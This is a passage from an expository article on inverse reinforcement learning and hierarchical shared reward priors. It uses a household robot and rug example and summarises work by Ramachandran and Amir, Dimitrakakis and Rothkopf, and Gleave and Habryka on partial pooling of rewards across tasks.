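# Shared reward priors: learning what many tasks' rewards have in common

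## Why inferring a reward needs a prior

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what someone wants a system to do from evidence such as demonstrations of a job or choices between possible outcomes. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the system then acts to score well. The evidence is rarely enough to single out one reward function, so every method adds assumptions about which rewards are plausible. A shared reward prior is a set of such assumptions that a system learns from many related tasks and applies to each. A "task" here means one inference problem with its own reward function: a job, an environment with a goal, or one person's preferences.

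A household robot carries cups from the kitchen to a table, and a rug lies on the straight line between them. The robot can drive over the rug, which saves time but leaves wheel marks, or it can go round. The owner has in mind how heavily the robot should penalise driving over the rug, or at least behaves as if they do, and the robot has to work out that penalty.

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment (where the robot is, whether it holds a cup). An *action* $a$ is something the robot can do there, and a table of probabilities gives the chance of each next state. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, though some authors let it depend on the state alone or on the next state as well.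 One run through the environment is a *trajectory* $\tau$, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy when the reward is known.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a common simplification throughout, writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_k\phi_k(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ describe the situation, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each feature matters. For the robot, one feature can count the steps it takes and another the rug squares it enters. Suppose their weights are $-1$ and $-c$, with no discounting. If the straight route takes four steps,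 two of them on the rug, its return is $-4-2c$. A six-step detour that avoids the rug has return $-6$, so it is better exactly when $c$ is greater than 1.

Someone could set $c$ by hand, which is reasonable for a single rug but quickly becomes impractical for more complicated tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward function, and most real tasks are far messier, especially when they involve people.

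### One task does not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi's examples include helicopter flight, where researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, and the prediction of taxi routes. An early paper on the problem, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is large, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

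Throwing out the zero reward does not help much. Suppose the owner steers the robot round the rug once. If the owner acts optimally, we can conclude only that $c$ is at least 1. A penalty of 1.1 and a penalty of 100 lead to the same path in this room. They lead to different paths in another room, where crossing again means two rug squares but going round takes ten extra steps. There the detour is worth it only if $c$ is above 5.

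In an example from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), an expert keeps returning to one state and taking an action there that leads back to it with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three states explains the behaviour about equally well.

Some ambiguity about the reward would remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much for most of the usual kinds of evidence. Two changes to the reward can't be detected from any demonstration. The first, potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a trajectory except at the ends, so they don't give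 any policy an advantage over another. The second shifts reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Demonstrations from a noisy expert of the softmax kind described below leave only these two ambiguities, plus the rewards of anything out of reach. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert leave more ambiguity.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to act well in the room where it learned, but it becomes a problem when the robot moves elsewhere. Gleave and Toyer observe that some of the competing rewards do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward that depends on the next state can fit the training environment perfectly and still take any average value for each action whose consequences differ in the new environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch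 found that evidence from the same person in several sufficiently different environments narrows the set of possible rewards, but a single task supplies only one environment.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's response was to stop looking for the one right answer and compute a probability for every candidate. For evidence $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

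$P(R)$ is the *prior*, the probability of a reward function before we see the evidence. The *likelihood* $P(D\mid R)$ is how probable the evidence would be if $R$ were the true reward, and the result $P(R\mid D)$ is the *posterior*. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now take two rewards that give the evidence the same likelihood. Dividing one posterior by the other leaves

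$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

and this stays true however much evidence of that kind accumulates. People often think of a prior as a starting guess that data will eventually wash out. Between rewards that the data cannot tell apart, it never washes out.

The likelihood requires a model of how people produce the evidence. For demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir let $Q^*(s,a)$ stand for the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and assume that the expert chooses by a softmax rule:

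$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ expresses confidence in the expert. When $\beta$ is near zero, the expert chooses almost at random, and when it is large, the expert almost always takes the best action. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the probability on entire sequences of decisions. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, their model is

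$$P(\tau\mid R)=\frac{\exp(G(\tau))}{Z(R)}$$

where $Z(R)$ sums $\exp(G)$ over every feasible trajectory. Each extra unit of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. The restriction to deterministic environments matters. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a slow safe path or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a reward of −100. If one simply multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities, good luck becomes something the agent can buy at a small fixed price, and the model can predict that a sensible agent will gamble. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, avoids this by modelling each action given only what the agent knows when it acts.

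The first room has two possible routes, and the trajectory model gives the detour a probability of $1/(1+e^{2-2c})$. This probability is 12% if the owner does not mind the rug ($c=0$), 50% at $c=1$ and 88% at $c=2$. By $c=10$ it is within a ten-millionth of 1, so increasing the penalty further has no measurable effect.

People can also compare trajectories instead of producing them. The standard model of pairwise comparison, the Bradley–Terry formula, has the same shape:

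$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid R)=\frac{\exp(\beta G(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta G(\tau_1))+\exp(\beta G(\tau_2))}$$

In the first room, with $\beta=1$, asking the owner which of two recordings is better therefore gives exactly as much information about the reward as one demonstration. Comparisons have the advantage that the robot's side picks the recordings and can include routes that no owner would demonstrate. Gleave and Toyer consider this a way around the ambiguity of IRL that requires extra mental work from the person answering.

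Skalse and colleagues also found that a judge who makes mistakes reveals more about the returns than one who never does. A perfect judge reveals only the order of the returns. If a judge prefers the detour 88 times in 100, the error rate also shows how far apart the two returns are. This inference depends on the assumption that errors follow this exact formula, and real people's errors may not follow it.

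A designer's hand-written reward is evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should read such a reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular test environments in mind, and not as the definition of it. If the designer tried the robot only in a flat without rugs, a rug penalty of zero is no sign that rugs are fine to drive on, since any other penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. Their model makes a written set of weights $\tilde\theta$ probable to the extent that a robot optimising it in the test environment $\tilde M$ would do well by the true weights $\theta^*$:

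$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^{*\top}\phi(\tau)\mid\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde\theta,\tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along a trajectory and $\pi$ is the robot's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the deployment map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that inferred a posterior over rewards, and planned for the worst reward among samples from it, reliably avoided the lava when it had a clean indicator for each terrain. It did less well when the designer's reward was defined on the output of a terrain classifier. They concede that the same caution would keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. *Simplifying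 Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the method combines these rewards by treating them as observations of one underlying reward.

### What the prior contributes when data are few

Suppose the robot considers only three rug penalties and has seen the owner take the detour once, in the first room. The table shows the Bayes' rule calculation for two priors, one that gives the three penalties equal probability and one that reflects a belief that most households care a little about their rugs.

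| | $c=0$ | $c=2$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the detour | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Even prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Posterior from the even prior | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Household prior | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Posterior from the household prior | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The average penalty is 5.9 under the first posterior and 3.0 under the second. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward has the smallest expected loss. So in the second room, where the break-even penalty is 5, the first robot goes round the rug and the second drives over it, even though both saw the same demonstration.

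The household prior spares the robot many pointless detours if this owner is typical, but leads it to ruin the rug if the rug is an antique. The second robot would need to see twelve detours in a row in the first room before it changed its conclusion about the second room. Its only evidence would be that the owner never cut across the rug, which an owner with $c=2$ should do about one time in eight.

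*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that a prior keeps a few data points from pulling an estimate away from the truth. This holds if the prior puts reasonable weight near the truth.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several hand-written priors. A uniform prior suits problems where nothing is known about the reward. A Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero suits problems where most states have rewards close to zero, and a prior with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few goals. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior that ties together the rewards of neighbouring states, and it did significantly better than the uninformed priors.

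Methods without an explicit prior tend to have an implicit one. Ng and Russell resolved ambiguity by preferring rewards under which the expert's policy beats the runner-up by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, this algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

The choice of features is a stronger assumption than any of these distributions. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features gives probability zero to every reward that the features cannot express, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the robot has no feature for rugs, it cannot learn that rugs matter, however many demonstrations it sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly say that if they had described the terrain in their lava world by its colour values, probably no weighting of those values would have come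 close to the true reward.

The rug example already uses a prior of this sort. It allows only two features and fixes the penalty for each step at 1, which rules out the zero reward before the owner does anything. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that finding suitable features may be most of the work for many tasks, which would cancel the benefit of IRL. A neural network that computes the reward from raw observations spares the designer that work, but many more rewards then fit a few demonstrations.

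So somebody has to supply the household prior in the table, and that person may know little about rugs. A manufacturer with robots in a thousand homes could instead estimate the prior from the owners' behaviour, but only if the homes have something in common. Gleave and Habryka say that if the rewards of different tasks are unrelated, no method does better than running single-task IRL on each one separately. They add that in practice similar tasks have similarly structured rewards. Every method for learning a shared prior assumes some version of this claim, namely that the rewards of related tasks resemble one another in a way that a system can learn from the tasks it has already seen.

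## A common distribution from which each task's reward is drawn

Suppose the robot's manufacturer can learn from a thousand homes. The simplest assumption about what the homes have in common is that their rug penalties scatter around a typical value, as people's heights do. The manufacturer doesn't know the typical value or the width of the scatter beforehand, but it can learn about both from the owners' behaviour.

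A *hierarchical model* expresses this with three layers of probability. The top layer is the hyperprior $p(\psi)$, a distribution over possible shared priors that the designer writes down before seeing any home. The symbol $\psi$ stands for whatever numbers fix the shared prior, such as its mean and variance. The middle layer is the shared prior itself, $p(R\mid\psi)$, from which every home's reward comes. The bottom layer is the likelihood $P(D_m\mid R_m)$ of home $m$'s data, for example the softmax rule or the trajectory model. Bayes' rule for all $M$ homes together is

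$$P(\psi,R_1,\dots,R_M\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)\propto p(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}p(R_m\mid\psi)\,P(D_m\mid R_m)$$

If we knew $\psi$, the product would split into $M$ separate problems, each ordinary Bayesian IRL with a known prior. Because we don't, data from the first home change what we believe about $\psi$, which changes the prior for the second. In lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, which use farms instead of homes, the same model yields an estimate for each farm, an estimate of the population of farms, and a prediction for an unobserved farm. For the manufacturer, this prediction corresponds to the robot's prior on its first day in a new home.

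The model assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling the labels of the homes leaves the prior probability of any set of rewards unchanged. The homes may differ, as long as the designer knows nothing that distinguishes them before the data come in. The Helsinki notes quote the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* on this: "In practice, ignorance implies exchangeability."

Exchangeability can therefore fail when we know something about a particular task. *Modelos Jerarquicos*, a set of study notes, gives the example of divorce rates in eight American states. If we don't know which states they are, we have to treat them alike. Once we learn that one is Nevada, which has an unusually high divorce rate, a prior that treats all eight alike is wrong even before we see the data. The same is true for a manufacturer that knows one customer deals in antique carpets. The usual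 solution is to include this knowledge in the model, for instance by letting the typical penalty depend on the rug's price, and to assume exchangeability only for the remaining differences.

### How much a task should borrow from the others

Two easy options are *no pooling*, which fits each home's reward from its own data alone, and *complete pooling*, which fits one reward to all the homes' data. A hierarchical model does *partial pooling*, which estimates each home's reward from both its own data and the other homes' data, weighted by how informative each is.

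The balance has a simple formula when everything is normally distributed. Take only the rug weight $\theta=-c$, the number that multiplies the count of rug squares. Let the weights of different homes have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let each demonstration give a noisy reading of its home's weight, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The average $\bar y$ of $n$ readings then has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

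$$-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{n(\theta-\bar y)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat\theta=w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here $w$ is the *own-data weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the home's own demonstrations. Suppose the typical home has a reward weight of −5, with $\tau^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, and one home's readings average −9.

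| Demonstrations $n$ | Noise variance of the average, $\sigma^2/n$ | Own-data weight $w$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | −5.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | −7.0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −8.2 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.94 | −8.8 |

After one demonstration, the robot's estimate is closer to the average home than to the reading, which it treats as mostly noise. After 16, the estimate depends mostly on what the owner demonstrated. No pooling and complete pooling are the extremes of the same formula. A case study for Stan, a program that fits Bayesian models, describes no pooling as an infinite population variance, which makes $w$ equal to 1, and complete pooling as a population variance of zero, which makes $w$ equal to 0.

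A real demonstration is a choice of route rather than a number with normal noise, and how much it reveals depends on the room. Under the trajectory model, the curvature of the log-likelihood roughly takes the place of $n/\sigma^2$. In the first room, where the detour is worthwhile above a penalty of 1, a demonstration from an owner whose true penalty is 1 has an effective $\sigma^2$ of about 1. If the owner's true penalty is 5, the effective $\sigma^2$ is about 750. With $\tau^2=1$, this owner would have to steer the robot round the rug about 750 times before the home's own data counted for half of the estimate. In the second room, where the detour is worthwhile above a penalty of 5, one demonstration would be enough. The degree of pooling thus depends on how informative the demonstrations are, and a home with a long record of uninformative ones still relies almost entirely on data from other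 homes.

### Where the mean and the variance come from

All this assumes that $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ are known, and if either is wrong, the error affects the estimate for every home. *Empirical Bayes* estimates them from the data and then treats the estimates as exact. Readings vary between homes because of both real differences and noise, so their variance is $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting the known noise variance, $\sigma^2/n$, from the observed variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$.

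One can try this on the baseball data in the Stan case study, which give the hits of 18 players in their first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season and their results for the rest of the season. The early batting averages run from 0.156 to 0.400 and have a variance of about 0.0049, of which luck alone would produce about 0.0043. Real differences between players therefore account for very little of the spread, and $w$ is about 0.11. As predictions of the rest of the season, the players' own early averages have three times the total squared error of a single figure of 0.265 for everyone, and partial pooling has slightly less error than the single figure.

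Partial pooling reduces the total error, but it makes the estimates worse for players who really are exceptional. Roberto Clemente hit 0.400 at the start and 0.346 afterwards. Partial pooling predicts 0.280 for him, which is further off than his own starting average.

Empirical Bayes works badly when tasks are few. In the rug example, the true $\tau^2$ is 1, but if the manufacturer has only five homes with one demonstration each, the subtraction gives zero or less in nearly half of all samples. The robot would then treat all homes as identical and ignore whatever any single owner shows it. With a thousand homes, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is typically off by only about 0.2.

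*Full hierarchical Bayes* keeps a whole distribution over $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ and averages the answer over it. After five homes, the robot is therefore still unsure how much homes differ, as it should be. However, somebody has to choose a hyperprior, and that choice has the most influence when there are few tasks, which is also when full Bayes is worth the trouble. It also takes far more computation. The teaching notes *Hierarchical models* list a third, cruder option, which is to set $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ by hand.

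### The Bayesian model for many tasks

Researchers brought the model into inverse reinforcement learning in two steps, both in 2011. In the first, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) considered a single task. They assumed a softmax expert, as Ramachandran and Amir had, but treated the confidence parameter $\beta$ as unknown, gave it its own prior, and sampled it together with the rewards. In their experiments, a policy that was optimal for the inferred reward scored better on the demonstrator's true reward than the demonstrator did. This is possible because the softmax model attributes some of the demonstrator's actions to error, and the robot has no reason to copy errors. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggested a hyperprior on reward functions as a promising extension, particularly for modelling a population of agents.

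Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) built that extension in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. For them, a task can be one person's next job or another person doing the same job with different preferences. Each task has a reward and a policy. The shared prior is a joint distribution over these pairs, and the hyperprior is a distribution over possible joint distributions. They chose full hierarchical Bayes over empirical Bayes and constructed the shared prior in two ways.

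The *reward-policy prior* first draws a reward function for each task, then draws a value of $\beta$, and uses the softmax rule to turn the two into a policy. The reward functions come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to one, so each function divides one unit of reward among the states. Fixing the total is useful because doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves a softmax expert's behavior unchanged. Without a fixed total, the data could not separate the size of the rewards from $\beta$, which determines how carefully the expert chooses.

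No formula gives the posterior of this model, so the algorithm approximates it by sampling:

1. Draw a shared prior from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward and a value of $\beta$ from that shared prior.
3. For each task, solve the planning problem for the drawn reward, work out the softmax policy, and compute the probability $p_m$ that this policy would have taken the actions in the demonstration.
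4. Give the whole draw a weight proportional to the product $p_1p_2\cdots p_M$.
5. Repeat $K$ times. The estimate of a task's reward is the weighted average of the rewards drawn for it.

Tasks influence one another in step 4, where a shared prior gets more weight if it tends to generate rewards that fit many of the demonstrations. The rewards drawn along with that prior then dominate the average. The weakness of this step is that a draw gets much weight only if its rewards fit all the tasks at once. If one random reward in ten fits any given task reasonably well, only one draw in $10^{20}$ will fit 20 tasks.

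Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also used a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It keeps one current guess, proposes a change, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how well the new guess explains the data compared with the current one, so it can stay near a good guess once it finds one.

The second construction, the *policy-optimality prior*, reverses the order. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the softmax assumption awkward and hard to justify, and thought it more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The method first infers the policy from the demonstration, which can be as simple as counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. It then asks under which rewards that policy would be nearly optimal. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the best achievable expected return from state $s$ under reward $R$, and $V^\pi_R(s)$ the return of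 policy $\pi$. The rewards for which $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal are

$$\mathcal R^\pi_\varepsilon=\left\{R:\ \max_s\left[V^*_R(s)-V^\pi_R(s)\right]<\varepsilon\right\}$$

Given $\varepsilon$, all rewards in this set are equally probable (or weighted as the designer chooses), and all others are impossible. Averaging over a prior on $\varepsilon$, such as an exponential distribution, then accounts for the possible degrees of sloppiness.

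In the first room, suppose we are certain that the owner always takes the detour, and the candidate penalties are 0, 2 and 10. If the penalty is 0, the detour scores two points less than the straight route, so the policy falls short of optimal by 2. If it is 2 or 10, the detour is optimal. With an exponential prior of rate 1, $\varepsilon$ is below 2 with probability 0.86, in which case only the penalties 2 and 10 remain possible. Otherwise, all three do. The posterior probabilities are 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48. The softmax posterior for a single detour, starting from an even prior, was 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50. The two models nearly agree, except that the policy-optimality prior doesn't favour 10 over 2, since the detour is optimal for both.

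In practice the algorithm draws $K$ policies, takes a finite list of candidate rewards, and fills a table with the shortfall of every policy under every reward. For this case Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a bound on the sampling error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\left(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and 10,000 samples, this is about 0.7, on a scale where values can reach 20. The bound requires a finite list of rewards. For a continuous range of rewards, the method draws a list at random, and the guarantee no longer applies directly. The bound limits only the error from drawing finitely many samples, not the error from a wrong model.

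### What the 2011 experiments found

The first experiments used the *chain*, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a row of states, with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew different rewards for different tasks and divided a total of ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The multitask model's advantage over imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. Part of that growth has little to do with sharing, because ten tasks with one demonstration each are much harder for an imitator than one task with ten.

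On a single five-state chain with increasingly long demonstrations, the policy-optimality method consistently outperformed imitation, while the simple sampler for the reward-policy prior converged slowly. The simple sampler draws rewards from the prior without regard to the demonstration, and a long demonstration rules out almost all of them. The policy-optimality method avoids this problem by starting from policies that already fit the demonstration.

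The second set of experiments tests pooling more directly. The environments were randomly generated decision processes with four actions, each leading to a different set of about a quarter of the states. Every task had its own reward and one 50-step demonstration from a softmax expert. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared their multitask sampler with the earlier single-task sampler, which they call flat and applied to all the demonstrations together. With 20 tasks, the flat model could still find policies that beat the demonstrator, but the multitask model was clearly better. As they added tasks, the multitask model improved further and the flat model slowly got worse.

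The flat model gets worse because it uses complete pooling, which fits one reward to every demonstration. Each additional task with its own reward worsens that fit. More data would help if the tasks had the same reward, but here it only gives a more precise estimate of an average that may not fit any task.

The growing gap is between partial and complete pooling, so it doesn't measure how much partial pooling gains over fitting each task alone. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also generated the task rewards from the same kind of hierarchical model that they fitted, in which Dirichlet distributions have parameters drawn from gamma distributions. This is a fair test of whether the inference works, but it is also the most favourable case for the shared prior.

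### Why the sampling does not scale

Each sample in the reward-policy model requires solving a planning problem for every task, because the softmax rule depends on the return from acting optimally after each action. The single-task sampler of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis took 10,000 samples per run, so at that rate 20 tasks would require solving 200,000 planning problems. This is quick with a handful of states, but for a robot that learns from camera images, solving a single planning problem takes a whole training run. Gleave and Habryka credit the 2011 work with a solid theoretical basis but call its inference problem intractable even for finite decision processes of moderate size.

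*Learning Driver Preferences for Freeway Merging Using Multitask IRL* (Bhat, 2017), a master's thesis, applied a close variant of the reward-policy model to recordings of about 1,500 cars near an entry ramp on a Californian motorway. The three tasks were driving before, beside and after the merging area. The model had 154 states, given by the distance and relative speed of the car in front, and seven levels of braking and acceleration, so each task had over a thousand reward values. The results differed from run to run with half a million samples, and still did with a million.

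Poor overlap between the prior and the posterior better explains why the runs disagree than missing data, which Bhat considers the main cause. With so little overlap, most samples get tiny weights, and the few that happen to get large weights determine the result. Bhat also points out that many states hardly occur in the recordings, so many rewards explain the driving equally well. That ambiguity widens the posterior, but it alone should not make runs disagree, because every sufficiently long run would still converge to the same posterior average.

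Faster computers have raised the limit but have not removed it. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, sampled rewards for several experts using modern numerical software on a computing cluster. They tested the sampler on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 or 30 demonstrations, and each likelihood evaluation still required a separate round of planning. Splitting the work across eight processors made it almost five times as fast, but the sampler then largely failed to group demonstrations by type of expert, because the processors' separate updates were inconsistent when the program merged them.

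### The same idea as a penalty

Gleave and Habryka gave up the full posterior and kept the part of the model that does the pooling. They assume that the reward weights $\theta_i$ of most tasks lie close to the mean $\bar\theta$ across tasks, and subtract a penalty for straying from it. For task $i$ the method maximises

$$\sum_j\log P(\tau_i^{(j)}\mid\theta_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

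where the $\tau_i^{(j)}$ are the task's demonstrations and the first term is the log-likelihood of maximum causal entropy IRL. The penalty is the logarithm of a normal distribution with its constant left out, so this is the middle layer of the hierarchical model, with $\lambda=1/\tau^2$. (In ordinary regression, where the squared error isn't divided by the noise, the same match reads $\tau^2=\sigma^2/\lambda$, as the online explainer *Hierarchical Bayes* has it.) A larger $\lambda$ means a narrower shared prior and more pooling.

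The algorithm climbs the gradient, which has a simple reading:

$$F(\tau_i)-F(\pi_i)-\lambda(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

$F(\tau_i)$ is how much of each feature the expert's trajectories contain, and $F(\pi_i)$ is how much the policy for the current reward would collect. If the expert spends less time on rugs than the current policy, the rug weight goes down. The last term pulls the weights back towards $\bar\theta$, the average across tasks. $\bar\theta$ isn't known in advance, so the method keeps recomputing it from the current estimates.

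The paper's loss sums over the demonstrations, but its gradient averages over them. An implementation that used this gradient as written would pull towards the mean just as hard after a hundred demonstrations as after one, and the weight on a task's own data would never grow.

In the terms used above, $\bar\theta$ is an empirical Bayes estimate of $\mu$, and $\lambda$ is fixed by hand. The method cannot choose $\lambda$ by the same maximisation, because if all tasks have identical weights, the normal density at those weights grows without limit as its variance shrinks to zero. The maximisation would therefore always choose complete pooling. The method also returns a single reward per task, with no measure of uncertainty for the robot to use. But each step takes only about as much computation as a step of ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, repeated for each task.

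### One demonstration instead of fifty

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty in a nine-by-nine grid containing walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. Three reward functions all give −1 for dirt, 0 for grass and −10 for lava, but they differ on gold and silver. Reward A gives 1 for silver and 0 for gold, reward B does the opposite, and A+B gives 1 for each. The algorithm got 1,000 demonstrations for two of the rewards and between 0 and 100 for the third, the target. It had no information about which cells were of the same type and had to learn a separate reward for each cell.

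With the penalty, the algorithm found a near-optimal policy after one target demonstration in its best run and after two in all five runs, which differed only in random seed. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and after 100, several of its runs still produced policies with negative total reward.

The other baseline, joint training, is complete pooling again, with a single reward learned from all the demonstrations. It did well when the target was A+B, but on A and on B it never reached a positive total, even in its best run. If the target is A, the other two rewards are B and A+B, which on average give 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver. The agent therefore learns to prefer gold, for which A gives nothing, and at most 100 of the 2,100 pooled demonstrations contradict this preference. If the target is A+B, the other two rewards average 0.5 for each metal, which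 is half the true values but in the right proportion.

The penalised method starts from the same misleading average. Without target demonstrations, it failed on A and B, as did every other method in the comparison. One or two demonstrations were enough to correct it, because it had already learned from the other tasks where the lava and the dirt were and had only the treasure left to learn.

Gleave and Habryka's learning curves show the best of five random seeds, which overstates the performance of every method, especially those whose results vary most between seeds. The comparison with single-task IRL still holds, because single-task IRL needed 50 demonstrations even with its best seed, while the penalised method succeeded in all its runs after two demonstrations. The figure of one demonstration is a best case. The test is also small, with three tasks on one map whose rewards differ only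 for two kinds of cell.

They then varied $\lambda$ and plotted averages over the seeds instead. With few demonstrations, the weakest penalty, 0.01, gave erratic results, as expected, since it is close to no pooling. The strongest, 1, was erratic too. Gleave and Habryka conjecture that such a strong prior makes the target's reward depend heavily on which demonstrations happened to be sampled for the other tasks. The middle value, 0.1, had the highest average and the least variation. They also used it for the headline results, so they tuned the method on the problem they reported. The choice mattered only when data were scarce. With 20 target demonstrations, all three values came close to the optimum, while single-task IRL still fell short.

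The penalty can also take forms other than a square. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing* (Li and Burdick, 2017) uses nearly the same scheme, with a baseline reward that belongs to the demonstrator and a penalty on each task's departure from it. It tests several penalties on path planning over hilly terrain, with up to twelve tasks that share terrain costs but have different goals. Sharing significantly improved the accuracy of the learned rewards. The best penalty on average was the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones. It probably did best because the tasks' true rewards differed in very few places, but by a lot. Each goal carried a large bonus in one task and none in the others, and a squared penalty is severe for departures that large. As a prior, the Huber loss corresponds to a distribution with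 thicker tails, under which an owner with an antique rug is unusual but not nearly impossible. A penalty based on information entropy did very badly, so the form of the shared prior can matter as much as the decision to have one.

Penalising weights makes sense when each weight has its own meaning, such as the penalty for a rug. In a neural network, a tiny change to one parameter may transform the reward while a huge change to another does nothing, so Gleave and Habryka used meta-learning for neural network rewards.

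Newer experiments with more tasks gave results similar to the gridworld's for the two extremes, complete pooling and separate fitting. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on simulated driving, navigation through four rooms, and a recommender system whose users tire of repeated topics. They measured how well each method recovered a task's reward in states that only other tasks had visited. Complete pooling stayed poor in all three environments. Separate fitting improved a great deal as the data grew from 100 to 10,000 decisions per task, but it came close to their own method, which builds all tasks from a few shared components, only in the driving environment. They also found that the computing time of separate fitting rises roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. The same would be true of Gleave and Habryka's penalty,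 since every task still needs its own planning at every step. The penalty reduces the number of demonstrations each owner has to give, but a thousand homes would still need about a thousand times the computing time of one.

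## When tasks fall into groups with different rewards

Suppose the thousand homes fall into two equal groups. Owners in the first hardly notice their rugs, so their rug weights are close to 0. Owners in the second would hate to see a wheel mark, so their weights are close to −10. A normal prior fitted to all the homes makes the average, −5, the most probable weight, even though no home has a weight near −5.

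Partial pooling then helps very little. If the variance within each camp is 1, the variance across all homes is 26, so the robot gives a single demonstration with noise variance 4 a weight of 26/30, or 0.87. Sharing reduces the expected squared error only from 4 to about 3.5. It can also move an estimate the wrong way. A reading of −7 almost certainly comes from a careful owner, but the robot adjusts it to −6.7, further from the careful owners' mean of −10.

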